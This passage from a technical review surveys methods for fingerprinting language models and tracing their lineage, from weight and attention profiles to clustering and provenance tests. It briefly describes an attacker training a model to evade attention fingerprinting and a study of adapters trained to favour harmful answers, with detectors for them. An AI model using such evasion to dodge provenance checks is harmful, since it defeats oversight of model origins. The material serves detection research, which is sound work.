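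The signature predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues estimated the scores of 499 models, each from the three most similar models in a random half of the collection. On MMLU the average error was 1.95 points, against 6.78 for LLM DNA. A random split puts close relatives in both halves, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising a model's family. In a stricter test within two families, the predicted ranking agreed significantly with the true one in seven of eight cases; the exception was MMLU for the descendants of Llama-2-13B. Computing a signature for a 7-billion-parameter model took 337 seconds, compared with 5,393 for LLM DNA.

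Pangu's signature had a similarity of 0.91 to that of Qwen2.5-14B, close to the 0.87 and 0.84 for two specialised models from the same Qwen line and far above the 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B or the 0.04 for Llama-2-13B. This agrees with the earlier finding and rests on a different property of the weights. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe Pangu as a Qwen derivative from the outset and use it to check their method, not to test that claim. The original Llama-7B also reached 0.92, even though it is a separate base model.

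### Attention on paired prompts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, describe the whole model by running it on pairs of prompts. They wrote 60 pairs on six subjects, and the two prompts in each pair differ by one word. For example, parallel lines "never" intersect in one prompt and "always" intersect in the other. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head produces a table of how much each token draws on each earlier token. For each head, the method subtracts the first prompt's table from the second's and keeps the three largest singular values of the result (the square roots of the eigenvalues described above). A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore yields 3,072 numbers for each pair of prompts.

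This subtraction compares two prompts within one model and does not remove the base model's contribution, so the result is still a whole-model profile. Compared with ordinary attention tables, it raised Code Llama's similarity to its parent, Llama-2-7B, from 0.51 to 0.99, and that of the mathematics model Llemma from 0.29 to 0.99.

Llemma is a hard test because it had about 700 billion tokens of further training. A cosine comparison of weights, like the one in the table above, gave it only 0.51. The attention profile also changed little after pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of a network to reduce the computing power it needs. All nine pruned descendants of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.987, including six that had lost entire structures and scored 0 on the weight comparison. A merged model scored at least 0.95 against each of its three parents. FuseLLM, made by combining the output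 probabilities of three different models, scored about 0.79 against the two parents whose base models differ from its own.

In a test with 36 relatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models, the two groups' scores overlapped, although the paper's summary reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. A cut-off of 0.25 identified all 36 relatives but also accepted eight unrelated models. Raising it to 0.90 excluded every unrelated model but missed eight relatives. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attention profile had an AUC of 0.988, a negligible advantage over the 0.987 of REEF, an older method based on activations.

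Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training a model to hide its attention pattern. An attacker who knew 12 of the 60 prompt pairs lowered the similarity on those pairs to 0.74, but it stayed at 0.99 on new pairs. This is a reason to keep the prompts secret and replace them from time to time. The experiment involved only one pair of models and a short training run.

### Models of different depth and width

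Differences in width cause little trouble for the weight profiles, because a standard deviation or an α is a single number whatever the size of the matrix. Differences in depth are harder to handle, because a curve with 28 points can't be correlated directly with one that has 32.

Yoon and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, stretch the shorter curve by linear interpolation. This matches the middle layer of one model to the middle layer of the other, which is a reasonable assumption if both have the same general shape but a poor one if someone has deleted particular layers. When a developer removes the last four of 32 layers, the remaining 28 still match the original's first 28 exactly, but stretching misaligns nearly all of them.

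Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead search for the best matching that keeps the layers in order and allows gaps. Between Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the search skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model, which agrees with an earlier matching based on activations. The remaining layers had a similarity of 0.89. However, searching for the best match also raises the similarity of unrelated models, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.77. The matching penalty separated the two pairs more clearly, at 0.26 for the related pair and 0.95 for the unrelated one.

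The attention method compares two models without matching their layers. For each model, it uses all the layers at once to build a 60-by-60 table of how similar the prompt pairs are to one another. It then compares the two tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tables are the same size whatever the models' depth and width, so the method only requires that both models receive the same prompts in the same order.

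Subtracting the base model's raw activations from a fine-tuned model's gives difference vectors that are directly comparable only among models that share a base. Two separately pretrained models may have activation vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one has no particular connection with the 500th in the other.

### Subtracting the base

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, run a fine-tuned model and its base on the same generic prompts, record the activations in the final layer, and subtract:

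v = average over prompts x of [ h_fine-tuned(x) − h_base(x) ]

where h(x) is the vector of activations. With fine-tunes of three open base models, these vectors formed distinct clusters by training domain. They also have an additive property: the vector of a model trained on two domains resembles the sum of the vectors for each domain alone. The method needs the model's internal activations, so an organisation can't apply it to models that it rents.

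Rane (2026) notes in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* that flattened adapter weights and embedded replies formed poor clusters in the same experiments. Rane set the harder task of naming an adapter's training domain when the classifier had never seen another adapter trained on the same dataset. Rane trained 36 adapters for one small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories or poems. The prompts, test splits and scoring were fixed before any training began.

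| What the classifier received | Correct out of 36 | Accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the adapter weights | 15 | 42% | 19–64% |
| Summary statistics of the activations | 22 | 61% | 42–81% |
| Replies to 200 neutral prompts | 23 | 64% | 42–86% |

Guessing would give 20 per cent, so the result for weights may be no better than chance. Rane had predicted that the weights would work best and the replies worst. The replies did just as well without token probabilities, so for this purpose a behavioural vector is no worse than a layer profile. The activation features don't explicitly subtract the base model's activations, but all 36 adapters share the same base model, and the classifier centres every feature on the collection's average, which has much the same effect.

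Vectors built from activations led to confusion between medicine and creative writing, perhaps because both consist of English prose, while vectors built from replies more often led to confusion between code and mathematics. This suggests that the two kinds of vector carry partly different information about the training data.

The classifier recognised adapters much more easily when they were trained on a dataset it had already encountered, with 100 per cent accuracy from weights or activations and 94 per cent from replies. A pilot had also produced a perfect score for domains, but a control experiment showed that the classifier was recognising datasets. Tight clusters of difference vectors can therefore come from repeated datasets, and researchers need to hold out whole datasets to test whether a cluster represents anything broader.

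The weight statistics also failed to transfer between adapters of different rank (the number of columns in B). Rane trained the classifier on adapters of rank 16 and tested it on ten of rank 8 or 64. It classified three correctly from weights, six from activations and eight from replies. When using weights, it labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, apparently because the size of the update changes with the rank.

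#### One update, many files

Comparing adapter files directly can also make equivalent adapters look different. An adapter stores its update to a weight matrix as two matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update, and many different pairs have the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file but leaves the model unchanged.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity by computing the singular values and directions of the product before comparing anything. On adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a network trained on this form predicted scores on a science exam with a correlation of 0.99 to the true scores, compared with 0.72 for a simple network trained on the raw files. Predicting which emotions an adapter's training text expressed was far harder, with an AUC of 0.61. In a search for similar adapters, the method did much better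 than raw cosine similarity on average, but worse for adapters trained on mathematics word problems.

### Adapter spectra and harmful answers

Knowing that a model learned from medical text is not enough to tell whether it gives dangerous answers. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to link what a model learned to whether it gives such answers, using 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" adapters learned to imitate good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of the 14 learned to favour harmful answers and six learned to favour unhelpful ones. Ten more came from steering, which writes a chosen direction into the adapter without training. The last four were left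 over from an earlier trial.

Paul computed the size of each adapter's update, the spread of its singular values, and the angle between its main directions and those of the average healthy adapter. A classifier using these features separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also perfectly separated the harmful DPO adapters from the unhelpful ones.

The first result is weaker than it looks because every healthy adapter was trained by imitation and every altered one by some other method. A classifier that recognised only the training method would also score 1.00. Healthy adapters trained by DPO on the original preferences would have been a proper control. The comparison of harmful with unhelpful adapters is fairer, since both were trained with the same method and settings, but its test set contained only five adapters. The adapters also shared a random seed, so those in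 the test set were probably very similar to those used for training.

The direction of the update mattered more than its size. Size mostly reflected the length of training, and in a pilot with six adapters it did not distinguish the two objectives. At 600 steps in the earlier trial, the altered adapters' summary statistics were within 4 per cent of the healthy average, even though their behaviour had diverged most. Rane's weight statistics also left out direction, which may be why they did so poorly.

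Paul then gave the adapters 330 harmful requests and used a small safety classifier to judge the replies. The adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6 per cent of the requests, while the healthy ones complied with 11.2 per cent. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the weight-based score and the compliance rate was 0.72.

Nearly all healthy adapters scored close to 0.001 and nearly all DPO adapters close to 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects which of these two clusters an adapter fell into. Adapters trained to be unhelpful scored just as high, though they complied with only 15.3 per cent of the requests. An organisation relying on the score would have flagged both groups as equally dangerous. Among the harmful adapters alone, ranking by update size gave almost the same order as ranking by compliance, but both size and compliance rose with the number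 of training steps, and Paul reports this finding as exploratory.

The classifier also failed on steering, a method absent from its training data. Trained to tell DPO adapters from healthy ones, it rated every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. The steered adapters could not produce coherent text, so this result may reflect a failed way of making adapters more than it reflects steering in general.

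### Pruning, merging and further training after the subtraction

The operations that barely change a whole-model profile can hide the effects of fine-tuning in a difference vector. Pruning is probably the worst, because setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, whereas fine-tuning might have changed it by 1 per cent. Subtracting the base's weights from those of a pruned fine-tune would then mostly show which weights the developer removed. If the investigator knows how to prune a copy of the base in the same way, that copy would be a fairer reference.

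Merging two fine-tunes of a base W by averaging their weights, W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂, gives W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2. The merged model keeps all of the base and half of each parent's changes. If Δ₁ contains a fault, an investigator has to find it in a weaker form, mixed with Δ₂. With ten parents, the merged model keeps only a tenth of each parent's changes. Activation vectors are additive, which suggests that they would behave similarly, though activations don't change in strict proportion to changes in the weights.

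Further training makes the difference larger, but in Paul's experiment its direction still identified the objective after anywhere from 50 to 2,000 steps. That experiment used one continuous course of training on one kind of data, while many models go through several. For example, Llemma descends from Llama-2 through Code Llama, so subtracting Llama-2 leaves the combined effects of training on code and mathematics. Isolating the effect of the mathematics requires subtracting Code Llama instead, but a whole-model profile that identifies only the original base will not reveal this intermediate parent.

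## From distances to groups and family trees

Once every model has a vector, an investigator can calculate the distance between each pair of models and record them all in a table called a distance matrix. A clustering algorithm then uses the table to group the models. It works the same way for behavioural vectors and layer profiles because it uses only the distances, which don't show why two models are close.

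An invented example with five models shows how this can go wrong. Base X has two fine-tunes, x1 and x2, and base Y has one, y1. Fine-tuning barely changed x1 but changed x2 and y1 a lot. Because x2 and y1 learned from the same data, they became more alike.

| | X | x1 | x2 | Y | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| x1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
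| Y | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| y1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

### Average linkage

Average linkage, also called UPGMA, starts with every model in a group of its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the mean of all the distances from a member of one to a member of the other. On the five models it goes as follows:

1. X and x1 are the closest pair, at 0.05, so they join.
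2. The next smallest distance is the 0.20 between x2 and y1, so they join too.
3. The new pair is (0.45 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.375 from Y, and (0.30 + 0.32 + 0.45 + 0.46) / 4 = 0.3825 from the group of X and x1. It therefore joins Y.
4. The two remaining groups join at 0.425.

The result is a dendrogram, a tree whose branches meet at the distance where the groups joined. Cutting it just below 0.425 leaves two groups, one with X and x1 and the other with x2, y1 and Y. This puts x2 in the wrong family, so if X had a backdoor, the organisation with 200 models would overlook x2. The margin was only 0.0075, so noise in the measurements could easily have reversed the outcome.

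### Neighbour joining

Average linkage is most reliable when all the models have moved about equally far from their common ancestor, which is not the case here. Biologists developed neighbour joining for species that evolve at different rates. For n models, it computes

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

for every pair, where d is the distance between the two models and R is the sum of a model's distances to all the others. It joins the pair with the lowest Q. Two models that are far from everything else can therefore join even if the distance between them is fairly large.

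X and x1 again join first, with a Q of −2.50. The algorithm replaces them with a new point u, whose distance to any other model k is [d(X, k) + d(x1, k) − d(X, x1)] / 2. So u is 0.285 from x2, 0.43 from y1 and 0.485 from Y. Among the four remaining points, Q is −1.565 for y1 with Y and −1.465 for x2 with y1. So y1 joins Y, which leaves x2 with X, and the algorithm recovers both families correctly.

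Neighbour joining would have made the same mistake as average linkage if the shared data had brought x2 and y1 to within 0.10 of each other. Its tree also has no root, as in PhyloLM, so it doesn't show where descent began. Both algorithms place every model at the tip of a branch, so X looks like a sibling of x1 instead of its parent.

### Where to cut, and how to judge the groups

An investigator must choose how many groups to take from a dendrogram, either by fixing the number in advance, by fixing a maximum distance, or by trying several cuts and keeping the one that scores best on a quality measure. In the example, no maximum distance separates related models from unrelated ones. Two of the three true parent–child pairs are 0.30 apart, and any limit that accepts them also accepts x2 and y1, which are unrelated but only 0.20 apart. An investigator who knows which models are bases can avoid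 this problem by comparing each fine-tune only with the bases. This assigns all three fine-tunes correctly, including x2, which is 0.30 from X and 0.45 from Y.

Researchers commonly use four measures to judge the result, and each of them can miss something important:

- **Cophenetic correlation** is the correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the dendrogram joins each pair. It is 0.85 for the average-linkage tree above, which shows that a tree can represent the distances faithfully and still put a model in the wrong family.
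- **Silhouette**, the measure of compactness used for the spectral signatures, is (b − a) / max(a, b) for each model, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Here it averages 0.49 for the wrong groups and only 0.38 for the true families.
- **Adjusted Rand index** counts the pairs of models that two groupings treat alike, rescaled so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. It needs correct family labels, and it ignores how narrowly a model missed its group: with one model of five misplaced, the example scores 0.17.
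- **A permutation test** shuffles the family labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels fit the distances as well as the real ones. A low count shows that labels and distances are related, but not how closely, or whether ancestry is the reason.

The silhouette scores are also too close to show where to cut the example. Two groups score 0.487, and three groups, with Y on its own, score 0.485 if Y is given a score of zero for being alone in its group.

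### The single-token census

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, applied average linkage to 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Each model's fingerprint is its one-word answers to ten trivial requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour, a city or a coin flip. Bruckner put each request in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gives 40 combinations. Most models answered each combination 30 times at temperature 1 and three times at temperature 0; expensive ones answered 15 times at temperature 1. The census took 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

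Models are bad at making random choices. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Across all models and requests, the most common answer typically made up 71 per cent of the replies.

The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their answers, averaged over the combinations:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

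Here p and q are the two models' answer frequencies, and H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, which is 0 if the answer never varies and 1 if two answers are equally likely. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31.

Two halves of one model's answers had a median distance of 0.140, compared with 0.463 for two different models. This gap is large enough to check fairly reliably whether a service runs the model it advertises. When the cut-off was set to make false acceptances and false rejections equally common, each happened 7.3 per cent of the time, or 10.6 per cent with only eight of the 40 combinations. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from another provider, and Llama 3.2 3B had a distance of 0.716 between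 two providers.

Recovering families was much less successful. The dendrogram represented the distances well, with a cophenetic correlation of 0.886. Assigning each model to its nearest neighbour's family was right for 59.5 per cent of the 163 models with a relative in the census, against 18.4 per cent by chance. But when Bruckner cut the dendrogram into 19 groups, to match the number of family labels, the adjusted Rand index was only 0.023, hardly better than random grouping.

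The chance figure of 30 out of 163 is, if anything, too strict, because it is the score from answering "Qwen", the largest family, every time. Picking another model at random would match the family only about 9 per cent of the time. Success also varied widely by family. Nearest neighbours identified 90 per cent of the GPT models and 83 per cent of the Chinese GLM series, but only 58 per cent of the Llama models and 55 per cent of the Gemini models.

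#### Why neighbours can work when groups do not

Bruckner attributes the low index partly to the labels, because 17 unrelated models share the label "other" and some families have only one member. These labels can't be the main reason, because the "other" models account for less than 12 per cent of the pairs that share a label and only two models had no relative.

The more convincing part of the explanation is that the shortest distances contain the information about lineage. Suppose two families each consist of three pairs of near-twins, with twins 0.1 apart and every other distance about 0.5. Each model's nearest neighbour is then a relative, so the nearest-neighbour method is always right. But the distances don't show which pairs belong to the same family, so cutting the tree into two groups divides the pairs arbitrarily. A model series with several sizes and generations could easily produce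 this pattern, because each model may have one close relative and many remote ones. Average linkage can also assign most of its groups to a few outliers and leave nearly everything else in one large group.

A pilot study for the census used 14 models, a large and a small one from each of seven families. A permutation test found that distances were larger between families than within them, with a p-value of 0.0008. The families clearly leave a trace in the answers, but the test doesn't show that an algorithm can separate them.

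Heavy further training can remove the trace of a model's origin. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented Llama derivative, was 0.303 from its nearest Qwen models and further than that from every Llama model. But Cogito v2.1, which Bruckner had labelled "other", was closest to three DeepSeek models, and its developer had trained it from a DeepSeek base. A nearest neighbour can therefore usefully suggest where to look for one model's parent, but the organisation could not use these groups to list all the descendants of its defective base.

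### Groups by developer

An average silhouette can hide large differences between groups. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and collected the text each model wrote while choosing its moves. Affonso turned 41,520 of these reasoning traces into vectors based on word frequencies, then grouped them by developer.

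Anthropic's models grouped together, but the other developers' models showed no overall grouping by company. Anthropic's six models had silhouette scores from 0.20 to 0.62, with an average of 0.48, while the scores reported for OpenAI's models ran from −0.54 to −0.68. A negative score means that a model is closer to another developer's group than to its own. GPT-4o Mini, for example, was closer to Claude Haiku and to Google's Gemini models than to GPT-5 Nano. The overall silhouette was 0.001, which suggests no grouping across the full set of models. Models from different companies were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company, but without Anthropic the ratio was 1.0.

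Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training method gives its models more consistent habits, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause. Word frequencies mostly reflect vocabulary, and Anthropic's models used "fairness" two to three times as often as others. Some of the contrast may also come from the opponents the models faced, since four of the six Anthropic models played only against fixed strategies, while most of OpenAI's also played against other models.

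Even within this tight group, behaviour varied widely. Anthropic's two cheaper models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its four larger ones about 70 per cent. Using a cheaper model to predict how the larger ones would behave would have underestimated their cooperation rate by about 30 percentage points.

The study's average-linkage tree also shows why it matters where a tree is cut. Its first split separated all 25 models from nine simple rule-based players that Affonso included for comparison, so cutting it into two groups would not have separated the models by developer.

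### Merged models and siblings

Clustering always produces a tree, even when the real lineage has another shape. For example, a merged model has several parents, but a tree gives it only one closest branch. Suppose M lies halfway between its parents P and Q, which are 0.40 apart, so M is 0.20 from each. Average linkage has to join M to one of them first, say P. Q then joins at 0.30, the mean of its distances to M (0.20) and P (0.40). The tree makes Q look more distantly related to M than P is, although M inherited equally from both.

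Siblings cause a different problem, because Laufer and colleagues found that they have more similar metadata than parents and children do. The researchers used only fine-tuning links, leaving out merges so that each model had a single parent. They estimated the averages from samples because there were almost 120 million sibling pairs.

Siblings being closer to each other than to their parent makes sense if fine-tuning tends to change all children in the same way. Random changes would have the opposite effect, because each sibling would drift from the parent in its own direction. Suppose each child moves a distance c in a shared direction and a distance e in a direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles to each other. Each child is then √(c² + e²) from its parent and two siblings are e√2 apart, so the siblings are closer to each other whenever c is larger than e. With c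 = 0.3 and e = 0.1, each child is 0.32 from its parent and 0.14 from its sibling.

Fine-tuned models' metadata tends to change in a common direction. For example, they often list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English only. This doesn't show whether siblings also answer alike, but they plausibly do, because chat fine-tunes all learn to reply to a text, while their base model continues it. If so, a clustering algorithm would join the chat models first and add their parent last, as if it came from outside the family.

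### Which model came first

Distances and correlations are symmetrical, so neither shows which of two models descends from the other. Finding that out requires a quantity that fine-tuning usually changes in the same direction. For models with public weights, an existing method, MoTHer, links models with similar weights, then infers the direction of descent from kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur among the weights.

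#### Following the gains from each round of training

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use token probabilities to infer which model is the parent and which is the child. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives its training examples, and a child should inherit much of this gain. The researchers feed each model a prompt with its correct answer and average the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. For each task, δ(f → m) is model m's average minus model f's.

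If f is the parent of m, δ should be clearly positive for the one task that m has just learned and close to zero for the others. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should show a gain. If f is a descendant of m, at least one δ should be negative. A method called TRACE-Edge combines these expectations into a score for every possible parent:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest values and δ_min is the smallest. As an invented example, let base r have a child g that learned mathematics, with a gain of 0.5. From g, one developer trains c on translation, with a gain of 0.3, and another trains s on summarisation, with a gain of 0.4. The candidates for the parent of c score as follows:

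| Candidate | Mathematics | Translation | Summarisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, the parent | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| r, the grandparent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| s, the sibling | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The true parent, g, scores highest. If c is instead treated as the parent of g, the score is −0.3, so the method also recovers which model came first. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. The method can wrongly favour the grandparent when one task has a very large gain. If mathematics had raised the average by 0.9, r would have scored 0.6, higher than g. This may matter in practice, since Ogawa and colleagues found a far larger gain on their mathematics dataset than on other tasks.

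A simpler variant, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base. It then picks each model's parent by finding another model whose list is the same but with one task missing.

The test used 25 trees of seven or nine models, which the researchers trained themselves from two Llama bases and one Qwen base. They told every method which model was the root. The table gives the share of models whose parent each method identified:

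| Method | Tested on the training examples | Tested on new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Linking models with similar outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Calling every model a child of the root | 32% | 32% |

TRACE-Edge's advantage over output similarity depends mostly on access to the actual training examples. With new examples, it was only slightly better on average, and on the trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B it found 23 per cent of parents, fewer than the trivial guess. On the training examples, 22 of 24 gains from an ancestor's task were still visible in the descendant, compared with 11 of 24 on new ones.

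Ogawa and colleagues also estimated the root of each tree by picking the model whose average varied least from task to task. This was correct for 22 of the 25 trees with training examples and 15 with new ones. The method still needs a list of every task used for fine-tuning and a collection with no missing generations, and it can't handle merges. An organisation that has commissioned a series of fine-tunes from a supplier might meet these conditions, but a collection of models from the internet rarely would. Where the weights were available, linking the models with the most similar weights recovered every parent–child link in all 25 trees, but not the direction of the links.

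#### Testing a claimed parent

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, check a claim that model P is the parent of model C using both models' weights. They build a third model with the weights θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C, where θ₀ is the starting point of P's own training. This third model is supposed to represent the knowledge that C lost or altered during fine-tuning. For language models, each of the three answers 300 prompts five times. A small network then combines the vectors of C and the third model, and the score is the cosine similarity between the result and P's vector.

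The evidence of descent comes from the network, which learned to give high scores to known parent–child pairs and low scores to other pairs, so the method depends on having good examples. The subtraction alone can't show descent, because the weights of C and the third model add up to θ₀ + θ_P for any two models of the same shape, related or not.

In families of image classifiers, the scores fell with each generation. They peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, and were mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models. For language models from Hugging Face, the method identified 97 per cent of true relationships in the Llama-3.1-8B family, with false alarms for 2 per cent of unrelated pairs. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, it identified 99 per cent, with false alarms for 1 per cent.

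Distinguishing a parent from a grandparent is harder to assess for language models, because Shang and colleagues used pairs of siblings in place of grandparent-grandchild pairs. They argue that siblings, like a grandparent and grandchild, are two rounds of fine-tuning apart. But siblings can be unusually alike if their training changed them in the same way, so the AUC of 0.977 for the Llama family may not carry over to real grandparents. The main experiments test whether a claimed parent is the right one, not which of two models came first. The formula treats P and C differently, but a high score for a true pair doesn't show that the reversed pair would score low.

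Upload dates are an easy way to check which of two related public models is the parent. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face has recorded these dates since March 2022 and gives all older models that same date. But an upload date only shows when somebody published a copy, so a parent can have a later date than its child if the developer released the parent late or another user uploaded it again.

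## Testing whether two similar models share an ancestor

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a model, even when the real parent is missing from the collection. An investigator who finds a close match still has to show that the two models are more alike than unrelated models of the same kind would be.

Unrelated models can be very similar. Nikolić and colleagues compared small pretrained models by how often two models continued a prompt with the same token. The average pair agreed on 33 per cent of prompts, but GPT-2 Large and Megatron-GPT2-345M, which the researchers list as separate pretrained models, agreed on 64 per cent. An agreement of 50 per cent could therefore be good evidence of descent for some pairs but no evidence for others.

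Control models provide a baseline. A control should match the suspected parent as closely as possible in purpose and ability, but the investigator must be sure that it isn't an ancestor of the suspect. If the suspected parent is a French-language model for writing Python, the ideal controls are other French-language models for writing Python. The investigator then checks whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent more than with any of the controls.

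### How the provenance test works

The test built by Nikolić and colleagues has five steps:

1. Collect a set of random prompts. They had five chat models write incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
2. Record the next token that the suspect, the suspected parent and every control model give for each prompt.
3. Compute μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect matches the suspected parent, and μᵢ, the share on which it matches control i.
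4. For each control, use a z-test to calculate how probable so large a lead of μ over μᵢ would be if the true shares were equal. This probability is the p-value.
5. Apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are many comparisons. Declare descent only if μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

With T prompts, and with μ̄ as the average of the two shares, the usual z-test for two proportions is

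z = (μ − μᵢ) / √( 2 μ̄ (1 − μ̄) / T ).

Suppose the suspect matches its supposed parent on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest of ten controls on 55 per cent. The average match rate is 0.585, so the denominator of z is 0.022, z is about 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0007.

The correction sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no more than 0.05/10, or 0.005, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value, from the closest control, is 0.0007. The suspect passes because all ten p-values are therefore below even the strictest limit of 0.005.

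For a single suspected parent, the correction makes the test stricter than it needs to be. A false verdict requires a wrong result against every control that is truly at least as close as the suspected parent, and the chance of a wrong result against each of these controls is already at most 5 per cent. The correction matters more when the tester has no particular parent in mind and compares the closest of all the candidates with all the others.

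#### A paired test

The z-test treats the two shares as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but both come from the same 1,000. A paired test, such as McNemar's, ignores the prompts on which the suspect matches both models or neither. If b prompts match only the parent and c match only the control, then z = (b − c) / √(b + c). In the example b − c is always 70, but b + c depends on how far the matches overlap:

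| Prompts matching both models | Parent only (b) | Control only (c) | Paired z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 420 | 350 | 2.5 |
| 341 | 279 | 209 | 3.2 |
| 480 | 140 | 70 | 4.8 |

The middle row assumes that matches are independent, and its result agrees with the ordinary test. The actual overlap is probably larger, because some sentences have an obvious next word that most models choose. A paired test would suit the design better and would usually detect smaller differences with the same prompts.

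However, detecting smaller differences would not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, because both versions of the p-value account only for the choice of prompts. A low p-value means that the supposed parent would probably beat these ten controls again on new prompts, but it doesn't measure how often an unrelated model would beat them. If the supposed parent were an eleventh unrelated model of the same kind, it would come out closest one time in eleven, and with enough prompts its lead would nearly always be significant. Reducing the risk of such a false match to one in twenty takes 19 well-matched controls, regardless of the number of prompts.

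### Results on two benchmarks

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face. One has ten well-known models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned children of each. The other has 57 pretrained models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 383 models derived from them, and 148 with no known parent in the collection. The second collection's labels are less reliable because the researchers inferred some of them from model names or similar weights. For both collections, they used all the pretrained models as candidates and controls, without matching them to the suspect.

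Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true parent–child pairs that the test finds.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion | Recall, 1–4 billion | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall was 89 per cent on the larger models and 82 per cent on the smaller ones. Five different sets of 1,000 prompts gave results within a few percentage points of one another.

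Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, because smaller leads become significant and small leads are more likely to come from something other than shared ancestry. When models agree on about half the prompts, a lead over one control has to be about 3.7 percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level with 1,000 prompts, but only 2.1 points with 3,000.

Using too few controls does far more damage. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on the larger models and to below 10 per cent on the smaller ones. The smaller models include some specialised in fields such as medicine and coding, and four random controls often include no comparable model.

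When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100 per cent. But they picked the incorrect candidates at random, which made those candidates easy to reject. A real investigator usually suspects a parent because the two models already look alike.

The organisation with 200 models could run this test on all of them, including the rented ones, because the test needs only their text output. It could collect answers from the defective base model and the control models once, then reuse them for every suspect. If queries are expensive, it can select prompts on which the candidate and control models disagree. The researchers did this with 500 prompts instead of 3,000 and got about the same accuracy. However, prompts selected this way are no longer independent, so the p-values lose their formal guarantee.

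### Why unrelated models can pass

#### The same training data

Training on the same text can make two models more alike than a shared ancestor does. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models from nine families on 250 fixed prompts, mostly factual ones such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, they took each model's 20 highest-ranked tokens from a layer near the end of the network. They then divided the number of tokens two models shared by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists with eight tokens in common score 8/32, or 0.25.

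They also compared each model's tokens for one prompt with the other model's tokens for a different prompt. Any overlap comes from common vocabulary rather than the prompt, so they subtracted it to get a corrected score.

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
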